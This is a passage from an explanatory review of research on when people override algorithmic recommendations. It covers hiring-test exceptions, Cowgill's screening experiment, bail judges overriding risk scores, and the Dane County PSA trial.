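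Suppose one manager makes more exceptions than another and also hires worse workers. Her $k$ must be above zero. If it were zero, she could only be making more exceptions because she had better information, and she would then hire better workers than the other manager. So if exceptions came only from better information, the managers who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed at least as long.

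Hoffman and colleagues call $k$ "bias", but it also covers noise, because the model assumes only that $b_i$ is unrelated to the applicant's value. A manager who always favours fellow hockey players and one whose choices depend on her mood could have the same $k$, so the exception rate can't be used to distinguish them.

### Shorter stays

The main comparison is between managers at the same location. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time, after the researchers controlled for the size and colour mix of the applicant pools, the number of hires, the local job market and trends at each location. They estimate that a firm with managers at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one with managers at the 90th.

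They also compared locations, which let them use data from before the test was introduced. At a location with an average exception rate, testing lengthened tenure by about a quarter. Converted into percentages, their estimates imply a gain of about 45% where the exception rate was one standard deviation below average and about 9% where it was one standard deviation above.

Part of this pattern arises because the test has some predictive power. A manager who makes many exceptions hires more yellows and reds, who tend to leave sooner. Among hires with completed stays, greens lasted 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. A manager with useful private information should be able to overcome that disadvantage by choosing unusually good yellows and reds. Managers who made frequent exceptions did not overcome it. Their greens and yellows stayed about as long as other managers' greens and yellows,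 and their reds seem to have left somewhat sooner than other managers' reds.

The size of the effect depends on how exceptions are measured. Hoffman and colleagues tried three other measures, including one that gives two points for each green hire and one for each yellow, and they describe the results as generally robust. Eleven of the twelve estimates they report point the same way as the main result. Eight of those are statistically significant, and the other three could easily be due to chance. The one estimate that points the other way is also insignificant. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the 6% figure is not very reliable.

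### Passed-over applicants

A negative relationship between the number of exceptions managers make and how long their hires stay does not show that exceptions lower the quality of hires on average. If following the test exactly would give an average stay of 110 days, a manager who makes a few well-chosen exceptions might have hires who stay 130 days on average, while one who makes many, some of them foolish, might have hires who stay 118. Both would do better than the test alone. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how long the green applicants who were not hired would have stayed, which is the same selective labels problem as in bail.

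Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this problem. Sometimes a manager passes over a green applicant for a yellow one in the same pool, but the green applicant starts work later, so the data show how long both stayed. If the manager chose the yellow applicant first because she had information that the test did not capture, the yellow applicant should stay longer than the green one.

Yellows did not stay longer than the greens whom managers had passed over and later hired from the same pool. Those greens stayed about 4% longer, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero. The result is clearer for reds, since passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer.

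This is the study's most direct evidence about the exceptions, and it is much stronger against hiring reds than against hiring yellows. The yellow exceptions may have helped almost as much as they hurt. Rambachan found a similar pattern in New York, with the clearest mistakes at the extremes of predicted risk and little evidence of mistakes in the middle.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the managers, because it includes only those passed-over applicants who were eventually hired. If managers came back for the most promising ones, the greens they never hired would have been worse than the greens in the comparison. Some of the late starters may also have been unavailable in the first month rather than passed over, perhaps because they still had another job. Hoffman and colleagues reply that applicants who started after a longer delay were no better or worse than others, so availability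 alone should not produce the gap.

### Declined offers and other objections

The records show who was hired but not who was offered a job. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the hire counts as an exception even though she followed the test. These false exceptions could also explain the short stays, because where green applicants have better options elsewhere, yellow applicants may have them too and may soon leave.

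Hoffman and colleagues have several replies. They average each manager's exception rate over all her pools (18 for a typical manager), so one month of refusals matters little. They compare managers at the same location and adjust for local unemployment. They also repeat the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a manager is less likely to have run out of greens. These pools account for 84% of all hires, and the results hold.

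These replies deal with bad luck better than with lasting differences between managers. If one recruiter always handles the night shift, she may see more refusals and early departures than her colleagues at the same location, however well she chooses. The researchers adjust for the type of position, but only using the last position each worker held. Managers also did not receive applicants at random, so this comparison is weaker than the one between New York judges, who received cases by rota. The researchers had to leave about a third of applicants out of the pools because the records did not identify the manager.

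Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the test was less useful at some locations than others. They compared locations with different average tenures, unemployment rates, numbers of applicants and exception rates, and found that greens outlasted yellows, and yellows outlasted reds, more or less everywhere. A sensible manager at an unpleasant workplace might avoid greens because they can find better jobs elsewhere, but in that case greens should lose their advantage at such places.

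Managers may have knowingly hired people who would leave early because they would work faster, rather than trying to maximise tenure. Six of the firms recorded output per hour for some of their workers, 62,427 in all. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who completed 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4. That difference could be chance, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out more than a tiny benefit. The data are less informative about other goals. An employee of the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling vacancies on time. A recruiter who needs 20 people by the first of March may hire a red applicant who can start at once, even without expecting him to stay.

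Finally, these are averages, and some managers may have made excellent exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that discretion may be worth more in skilled or collaborative jobs, or where managers work alongside the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes. In the working paper's abstract, they say that firms can improve worker quality by limiting managers' discretion, but in the published abstract they say only that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, as well as because they know more. The evidence supports the later wording better. It shows that many exceptions were mistakes, but the case for a complete ban depends on how long green applicants whom nobody hired would have stayed.

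### An experiment that interviewed the rejected

Giving some rejected applicants a chance is a more reliable way to find out how they would have done. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes such an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. Normally, experienced screeners read each résumé and decided whether to invite the applicant to interview. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applications.

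The algorithm gave about 800 applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly assigned each of them, with equal probability, to a guaranteed interview or to the usual human screening. The screeners and interviewers did not know what the algorithm had recommended, and the interviewers did not know how a candidate had reached them.

This reveals how well the screeners' rejects perform, even though nobody can say which of the guaranteed candidates the screeners would have rejected. Suppose the coin puts 400 applicants in each group. In both, about 80 withdraw. The screeners interview about 200 of the "tails" group and reject the other 120, while all 320 remaining members of the "heads" group get interviews. The groups are alike apart from the coin, so the 120 extra interviews must go to the kind of people the screeners reject. If the "heads" group then produces 44 more job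 offers, the pass rate among those people is 44 in 120, or about 37%. In symbols, with $Z$ for the coin, $T$ for getting an interview and $Y$ for passing it,

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[T \mid Z=1] - E[T \mid Z=0]},$$

where every average is over applicants the algorithm approved.

Cowgill reports that 37% of these candidates passed. According to his introduction, they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen. About 87% of those offered jobs accepted. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

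When screeners reject a candidate the algorithm recommends, nobody normally learns how that candidate would have done. The experiment supplies those outcomes. The company already interviewed candidates whom the screeners liked and the algorithm rejected, so the experiment was not needed for them. Cowgill also repeated the comparison with the algorithm limited to as many interviews as the screeners, and the algorithm's advantage grew, so the result does not depend on the algorithm granting more interviews.

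There are good reasons for caution about the size of these effects. The March 2020 draft lacks several results tables and has placeholders where it should compare the algorithm's candidates with those only the screeners chose. Cowgill (2023) still listed it as a working paper on his CV. The productivity result probably rests on few people, since 120 extra interviews would lead to only about 38 extra hires. Lines of code are also a crude measure of productivity, although Cowgill notes that the company did not reward programmers for them and that colleagues reviewed each contribution.

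Most of these disagreements were also not overrides, because screeners in the "tails" group never saw the algorithm's recommendation. Disagreements in the other group were closer to overrides. Before those interviews, the company told screeners that the algorithm had chosen the candidate and asked whether they agreed. Excluding candidates who had withdrawn, they agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they didn't know the algorithm's choice. In the other 15%, the informed screeners would have overruled the algorithm, but the company interviewed the candidates anyway.

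The same screeners rated each candidate from 1 to 5. Alone, the ratings helped to predict who would pass the interview, but they added no predictive power once Cowgill included the algorithm's score. This analysis is close to the test of added information that Alur and colleagues define, although it uses the score rather than all the algorithm's inputs. The result is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure, which implies that among the algorithm's choices, the candidates screeners rejected were better than the ones they approved. Knowing the algorithm's choice may have improved the screeners' ratings, but it is unclear from the draft whether it did.

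Cowgill's experiment tests something narrower than the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues. The screeners had only the résumé, which the algorithm also had. They could look up an unfamiliar university, but they had not met the applicant, so they had little opportunity to gain private information. Their poor results show that they weighed shared facts badly. Cowgill found that a simple formula with a few well-chosen weights could deliver 70% to 90% of the algorithm's benefit. The company's employees met candidates only at the interview, where they still made the decision, and the experiment mostly measures success by those decisions.

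Cowgill also argues that the screeners' inconsistency helped train the algorithm that outperformed them. If they had always rejected applicants from lesser-known universities, the company would have had no record of such people passing interviews, and an algorithm trained on its files would have copied the prejudice. Because the screeners were inconsistent, some of these applicants got through, and they did better than the screeners usually expected. The algorithm's gains came mainly from candidates like these, including people without referrals or previous experience. A company that then follows the algorithm in every case no longer sees how the candidates it rejects would have done, so it may not notice if the algorithm's predictions go out of date.

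### More recent hiring studies

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment, compared whole hiring processes. It randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs to a structured video interview run by AI or to ordinary résumé screening. Of the candidates who reached the final human interview, 54% passed after the AI interview and 34% after résumé screening. Five months later, 23% of applicants in the AI group had new jobs, compared with 18% of the others. The AI interview collected information that a résumé does not contain, so the gain may come from better evidence as well as better judgment. The comparison also does not isolate cases in which a person rejected the AI's advice, and finding a job does not show that someone does it well.

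*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is closer to the question of overrides. It uses recruitment records from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters first see a list of candidates whom an algorithm recommends for a job, and they can contact people on the list or search for others themselves. On average, they contact about 23 people per job. Contacting someone from outside the list is a little like hiring a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. The records show whether each person replied and whether the reply was positive, which measures interest in the job, whereas the managers' exceptions in the 15 firms could be judged by how long people stayed.

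## Bail judges who override a risk score in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who see a risk score and a recommendation, may reject the recommendation for any reason, and receive their cases by rota. The New York judges also received cases by rota but had no machine-learning score to override, and the hiring managers had scores but did not receive applicants at random. The most lenient judges in Angelova and colleagues' study release more than 95% of defendants, compared with 82.9% for the most lenient fifth in New York, so there are fewer defendants for whom no judge's records show what happens after release.

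Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges do worse when they override than the algorithm alone would have done, and that 10% do better. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same headline split as the 2023 working paper, which supplies the detailed figures and standard errors. (A standard error measures how far chance might have moved an estimate. The truth usually lies within two standard errors.)

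### The court and its overrides

The data cover 37,855 cases at the city's main jail between October 2016 and March 2020, involving 27,503 defendants and 62 judges. The court sits day and night. Judges usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, the hearing generally takes less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attends. Most of what a judge knows about a defendant therefore comes from the report, which the researchers also had.

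The algorithm recommends detention only when the new-crime score is 6, the maximum, which happens in about 16% of cases. The report contains the two scores and the factors behind them. It also contains information the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's race, sex, address and telephone number, a description of the charges, and any concerns a pretrial services officer has noted. Officers suggest an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

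The recommendation does influence judges. At the point where it switches from release to detention, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. But judges override it in 18% of cases:

| Algorithm recommends | Judge's decision | Cases | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 28,208 | 14.4% |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | 3,784 | unknown |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | 3,142 | 29.2% |
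| Detain | Detain | 2,721 | unknown |

"Release" here means that the defendant got out at some point before trial, including by paying money bail, so defendants who could not pay count as detained. In 82% of the lenient overrides the judge had set money bail, and some of those judges may have picked a sum they expected to keep the defendant in jail. Angelova and colleagues treat a high bail as a decision to detain and a low one as a decision to release, which is reasonable on average. But whether any one case counts as an override may have depended on whether a relative could pay.

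### Comparing at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm when it releases the same share of defendants, $R_j$, using the measure $\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$. Matching the release rates removes disagreement over the threshold, so if a judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does, both release the same people and $\Delta M_j$ is zero.

If the rankings differ, the two lists are equally long but contain some different names. Let $q_j$ be the share of all defendants whom she releases and the algorithm would detain. The algorithm must then release an equal share whom she detains. The people on both lists cancel out, which leaves

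$$\Delta M_j = \frac{q_j}{R_j}\,(r_L - r_H).$$

Here $r_L$ is the misconduct rate of the people only the judge releases, and $r_H$ is the rate that the people only the algorithm releases would have had. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. She releases 8% of all defendants against the algorithm's recommendation and jails another 8% whom it would have released. If the first group commits misconduct 30% of the time and the second would have done so 10% of the time, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is $(0.08/0.80) \times 20 = 2$ percentage points higher than it would be under the algorithm.

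The court's records contain $r_L$ but not $r_H$, so the researchers had to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate some other way.

### Extending the line to full release

Because of the rota, each judge's share of the defendants who score at or below a given cut-off should be about equally risky. If a judge released her whole share, no outcomes would be missing, so her defendants' misconduct rate would show the average risk of everyone at or below the cut-off. An algorithm that released all of those defendants would have the same misconduct rate.

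Few judges release the whole pool at the higher cut-offs, but many come close, so Angelova and colleagues compare judges to estimate the misconduct rate at full release. They plot the misconduct rate among each judge's releases against her release rate within the pool. They then fit a straight line, giving more weight to judges whose misconduct rates are more precisely estimated, and read off its height at 100% release. For example, if judges who release 80% of a pool see 12% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release.

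They repeated this for nine cut-offs on the detailed new-crime score, which runs from 0 to 30. Five of the results are:

| Algorithm releases everyone scoring | Share released | Estimated misconduct rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or below | 69.4% | 11.5% | 0.7 |
| 17 or below | 79.9% | 13.0% | 0.8 |
| 18 or below (the actual recommendation) | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.8 |
| 20 or below | 92.1% | 14.2% | 0.8 |
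| Any score | 100% | 14.7% | 1.0 |

For release rates between two cut-offs, the researchers join the estimates with straight lines. A judge who releases 82.2% of defendants is halfway between the second and third rows, so the algorithm's misconduct rate at her release rate is 13.4%. If 16% of the defendants she releases commit misconduct, her $\Delta M$ is 2.6 percentage points.

The idea of extrapolating across judges comes from Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022) and Peter Hull's earlier work on hospital quality. To compare how judges treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull needed the average risk in each group, including those the judges had jailed.

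Extrapolation has one clear advantage over some of the New York tests because it does not assume that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others. Judges can differ in skill, because skill makes no difference at a 100% release rate, where nobody is detained.

The extrapolation can still go wrong if skill and leniency are correlated. Suppose the average risk in a pool is 15%. Judges who release 80% of defendants choose no better than chance and see 15% misconduct, while judges who release 90% choose well and see 13.5%. A straight line through these points gives 12% misconduct at full release, when the true rate is 15%, and this error makes the algorithm look much better than it is. Angelova and colleagues found skilled judges at all levels of leniency, which is somewhat reassuring, though their estimates of skill depend on the same extrapolation.

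The rota must also assign comparable cases to each judge. The researchers compared judges within the same shifts and periods, and defendants' recorded traits did not predict how lenient their judge was (p = 0.28). The evidence that judges received comparable cases is weaker for defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining (p = 0.06).

### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

Defendants released by the judges committed misconduct 2.4 percentage points more often, on average, than those the algorithm would have released at the same release rates (standard error 0.5 points), which amounts to about 300 extra offences or missed hearings a year. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points).

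Judges released 28,208 of the 31,992 people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.4% of those released committed misconduct. The rate was 15.9% among everyone the judges released, including people they released against the algorithm's advice. By a rough calculation, releasing everyone the algorithm recommended would have matched that 15.9% rate only if about 27% of the 3,784 people whom judges jailed against its advice had committed misconduct, nearly twice the rate among those released with the same recommendation.

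Worst-case bounds alone cannot rule out the possibility that the judges picked out such a risky group. When Angelova and colleagues applied these bounds to each judge, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

The extrapolation is much more informative. It puts the misconduct rate for all 31,992 at 13.8%, which implies a rate of about 9% for the 3,784 in jail. Even if the 13.8% is two standard errors too low, the rate for those in jail would be about 23%, still below 27%. This calculation ignores the adjustment for shifts. So the harsh overrides do not seem to have identified dangerous people whom the score missed. The people jailed may even have been safer than the people released with the same recommendation.

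The result does not depend heavily on the straight line. When Angelova and colleagues used a more flexible curve, the share of judges doing worse rose to 98%. They also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assuming the worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse (standard error 7.7). This check works because at least one judge generally released everyone at the lower cut-offs, which left little to assume.

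### What the judges were trying to prevent

Judges who cared mainly about violence, rather than missed hearings, should look better when only violent crime counts. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and for different groups of defendants:

| Version | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a line | 98% | 92% |
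| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants with a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants without a felony charge | 81% | 80% |

The judges look worst on violence, so a focus on violence can't explain their results. They come closest to the algorithm on missed court dates. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society changes little, and 91% of the judges still do worse than the algorithm.

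Judges may also pursue goals that the law does not allow, such as sparing parents or punishing certain crimes. If a judge was deliberately lenient with one kind of defendant, her overall results would suffer even if she predicted well within each kind. Angelova and colleagues split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and found that at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup. This test doesn't account for goals that cut across those categories, so a judge who protects people's jobs would still look like a bad predictor.

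Elections may also influence overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election gives a judge no information about the defendant, so some lenient overrides must reflect how much risk she is willing to accept rather than private information. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the algorithm more often brought no obvious benefit.

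### Worse than a lottery?

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is much less secure than the comparison with the algorithm, because its standard error is 14.1 points and the figure ranges from 14% to 92% in the table above. For felony defendants, most judges did better than random release, which suggests that they know something about risk in serious cases, but they still did worse than the algorithm.

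The lottery comparison also produces the study's most surprising result, that the court could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everybody. The rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, and the extrapolated rate for all defendants is 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the 6,505 people in jail would have committed misconduct if released.

Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of misconduct cases over the whole period by about 580, from roughly 4,985 under the judges' decisions to about 5,565, but some 6,500 people would have avoided detention. Angelova and colleagues estimate that full release would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits.

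The 14.7% figure is hard to take at face value. Together with the 13.8% for people recommended for release, it implies a misconduct rate of about 20% for people recommended for detention. Judges released just over half of that group, and 29.2% of those released committed misconduct. The people they detained would then have had a rate of only 8% or 9% if released. That would mean judges mostly detained the lower-risk defendants in this group and released the higher-risk ones.

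Noise can't produce that pattern. A judge who partly follows the score and otherwise decides at random will do worse than the score but better than a lottery. To do worse than a lottery, she has to systematically favour riskier people. Money bail might have this effect if the defendants who can raise the money are more dangerous than those who can't, but the study does not show that they are. A simpler possibility is that the 14.7% estimate of average risk is too low. An average of 16% is well within two standard errors and would eliminate the benefit of releasing everybody.

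This problem affects the main finding much less. A typical judge releases about 83% of defendants, so the researchers compare her with an algorithm that would release almost none of the highest-scoring group. The relevant estimate is close to the 13.8%, which is based on a pool of defendants whom judges released 88% of the time.

### The judges who do better

Each judge's $\Delta M$ is a noisy estimate, especially if she heard only a few hundred cases. Taken at face value, the estimates put 76% of judges above the algorithm's misconduct rate and 24% below it. But luck makes the estimates more spread out than the true values. A judge who is really 2 points worse than the algorithm appears 1 point better if luck lowers her estimate by 3 points. Because the average $\Delta M$ is well above zero, luck moves more judges from above zero to below it than from below to above.

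Angelova and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the judges' true gaps follow a bell curve and estimating how much of the observed spread is luck. This gives the 90% figure. A second method without that assumption gives 92%.

The 10% who do better are about six judges, and the study cannot reliably identify them. The standard error of 6.1 percentage points applies to this share too, so the data do not firmly rule out that no judge beats the algorithm. Replacing the court's simple score with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs reduced the share of judges who did better to 5%. Some of the better judges may therefore have been correcting a crude score rather than using information the algorithm lacked.

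There is stronger evidence that differences between judges persist. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the first to predict the second. Each additional point in a judge's predicted gap was associated with a later gap that was 0.69 points larger on average (standard error 0.27). After correction for noise, the correlation between the predictions and later performance was 0.64. It should have been close to zero if the differences were due to luck. This doesn't show that the best judges keep beating the algorithm, since a judge could consistently do better than her colleagues and still do slightly worse than the algorithm.

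To look for the causes of these differences, the researchers divided the judges into 43 "low-skill" judges, who each had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and 19 "high-skill" judges, who were all the rest. A judge with an 80% probability of doing worse than the algorithm would therefore count as high-skill. Defendants released by the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than those the algorithm would have released (standard error 0.7), but this difference exaggerates the judges' skill because the researchers used the same outcomes to choose the group.

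### What the better judges might know

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, states that a skilled judge and an algorithm can beat the algorithm alone because the judge has useful private information. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that most overrides do harm.

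The two groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. They overrode at similar rates, at similar scores, and for defendants with similar records. A judge's override rate did not significantly predict her performance, whereas in the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions had worse results.

Angelova and colleagues repeated the "predicted judge" exercise from New York, training a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The two predicted judges did about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The real judges in the worse group did 2.8 points worse than their predicted version; New York's judges had also done worse than theirs. Those in the better group did 1.7 points better than their predicted version, which the researchers take as a sign that these judges had useful private information. But luck would produce some of the same pattern,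 because a judge whose released defendants happened to behave well would be more likely both to land in the better group and to beat her predicted version.

To test whether the better judges' advantage came from facts in the written report, the researchers added the defendant's sex, race, housing, telephone and address to the model, along with violent charges, aggravating factors and officers' recommendations. These explained almost none of the advantage, which is puzzling because judges usually decide from the report before they see the defendant. The better judges may be noticing details that the researchers did not code, such as the particular circumstances of a charge, or the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

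The groups did differ in how they treated a few of these facts. Other things being equal, judges in the worse group were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, while judges in the better group were 3 points less likely. The worse group was also relatively more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult. Angelova and colleagues say that the address does not predict misconduct particularly well and that the violent charge does, but they do not report the supporting results.

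Release conditions differed more. At the same risk score, the worse group of judges was 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail (standard error 5.0). The better group was 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment (3.2), 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim (2.5), and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision (5.8). Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges who set money bail misjudge who can pay, and so release some dangerous people and detain some safe ones. Defendants released by the better group behaved better by 4.6 points after money bail and by 2.9 points after other kinds of release, but the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

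Treatment and supervision raise a further problem because they might change what defendants do. If supervision prevents missed hearings, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at telling who is risky. Her discretion would be valuable, but not because she has private information. The researchers cite evidence that money bail does not change behaviour, but this does not rule out an effect from treatment or supervision.

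In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much 19 factors mattered when they decided whether to set money bail. Judges in the better group were 16.4 percentage points more likely to give above-average weight to personal circumstances such as mental health, substance abuse and finances (standard error 8.1), and 19.0 points less likely to give it to race and sex (standard error 9.8). Because the sample is small and the judges answered more than a year after the last case, these results justify studying the factors further but don't establish which ones courts should use. They are consistent with the idea that knowing whether someone can pay helps a judge set bail sensibly.

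Having been a police officer was the only background trait Angelova and colleagues tested that predicted a judge's performance. Relative to the algorithm, former police officers had misconduct rates 2.5 points higher than other judges (standard error 0.7). Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict performance. The researchers speculate that police work trains people to decide fast, but they have no direct evidence of this.

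### After a shocking case

The clearest evidence of noise, which does not depend on the extrapolation, comes from how judges treat defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The next defendants have no connection to that person, and the judge is usually not the one who released him. A judge who becomes stricter with the next defendants anyway is reacting to something that is almost uninformative about their risk.

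Judges became stricter over the next four shifts. Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points on average (standard error 1.7), although the defendants' recorded traits had barely changed, and were back to normal by the fourth shift. Judges reacted mostly through harsh overrides, which became 5.2 points more common among people the algorithm recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

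The drop came from the worse group of judges, with a fall of 5.6 points compared with a rise of 0.2 points in the better group, although this contrast is less certain (p = 0.064). Angelova and colleagues add that misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, as one would expect if the extra detentions were badly aimed. But even if 30% of the extra people in jail would have committed misconduct, the rate among those released would have fallen by only about 1 point, which is hard to detect with a standard error of 2.5 points. A better reason to call the reaction noise is that it faded within a few shifts, although nothing had happened to make the next defendants safer.

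Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which private facts matter, or adding those facts to the algorithm. Either step requires knowing what the best judges see, which may be hard to learn in this court because its judges barely speak to the defendants. A judge who questions people in person might have more to add. In the Wisconsin court that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied, the judge classified cases more accurately than the algorithm alone.

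## A randomised trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin bail court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, effectively randomised whether the judge at a bail hearing saw a risk score. This created two comparable groups of cases, whereas the New York and mid-Atlantic studies had to rely on a rota to give different judges similar cases. In an analysis published in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the score helped the judge. They estimated that following its recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail. That seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study, in which about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

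### The score and the hearing

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner deciding on bail and the lawyers on both sides had access to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in half of the hearings, and none of them had it in the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the commissioners judges.

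The PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, plus a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The PSA calculates these scores the same way everywhere, but a local formula then combines them with the county's policies and resources to recommend either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, a set amount the person must pay before leaving jail. Either decision can lead to release or detention, because some people pay their bail and some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons, such as a request from immigration authorities to hold them.

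Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing for a defendant who had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them partly over a physical fight with his partner, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner said it was a close call and that he would go along with the PSA, and he ordered the signature bond.

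The analysis covers 1,891 cases and includes only first arrests. An October 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

| Recommendation | Decision | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail (harsh) | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond (lenient) | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
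| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Showing the judge the score reduced disagreement with the algorithm by about 6 percentage points. Only the disagreements in the last column are overrides, because the judge had no recommendation to reject in the other group. The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, so the score mainly changed which defendants received it. The algorithm alone would have set cash bail in 36% of cases, and this difference matters a great deal when comparing it with the judge.

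### Comparing two unknown error rates

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new offence, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. The court's records show only the false negatives, because no one can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem, and it leaves the judge's total error rate unknown with or without the score.

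The difference between the two rates can still be estimated. Suppose each group has 1,000 people:

| | Score not shown | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence (false negative) | 150 | 135 | −15 |
| Signature bond, no new offence (correct) | 600 | 605 | +5 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |
| False positives if 700 people would not offend | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| False positives if 800 people would not offend | 200 | 195 | −5 |

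Because a coin flip formed the groups, each should contain the same number of people who would not offend on a signature bond, apart from chance differences. That number is unknown, but each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. So if the judge correctly gives signature bonds to five more of them when the score is available, five fewer receive cash bail unnecessarily. In this example, the score prevents 15 false negatives and 5 false positives, or 20 errors in total.

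The two errors need not be equally bad. Let $\ell$ be the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative, so that $\ell = 2$ means unnecessary cash bail is twice as bad as a signature bond followed by a new offence. If $FN$ and $FP$ are the shares of all cases with each error, and $TN$ is the share of correct signature bonds, the total harm is $R = FN + \ell\,FP$. The effect of showing the score is then

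$$R_{\text{shown}} - R_{\text{not shown}} = (FN_{\text{shown}} - FN_{\text{not shown}}) - \ell\,(TN_{\text{shown}} - TN_{\text{not shown}}),$$

and the records contain everything on the right-hand side.

This calculation assumes that the score affects a person's later behaviour only through the bail decision. The commissioner in the hearing above told the defendant what the PSA recommended, which could have influenced the defendant directly, though the remark is unlikely to have changed much. Release conditions are a more serious problem. The local formula also recommends a level of supervision, and judges in Dane County can order monitoring or drug testing, but the analysis leaves these decisions out. If the score led to closer supervision and the supervision prevented offences, the calculation would wrongly count that effect as the judge choosing better people to release.

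The same judge also decided cases with and without the score. If the judge learned from seeing the PSA in some cases to assess the rest in a similar way, the two groups would look more alike and the trial would understate the benefit. Keeping only first arrests reduces some spillover between cases, but it can't prevent this learning.

### Little effect from showing the score

Showing the score did not significantly change false negatives, false positives or total errors when the outcome was an arrest for a new crime. It also did not significantly improve decisions for men, women, white people or non-white people considered separately.

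Ben-Michael and colleagues also divided the cases by recommendation, to see whether the score helped the judge choose when to depart from it. When the PSA recommends cash bail, a judge who hasn't seen the recommendation may give a signature bond instead. If seeing it makes the judge more selective, the number of these signature bonds should fall mainly among people who would go on to offend. The results again showed no significant improvement.

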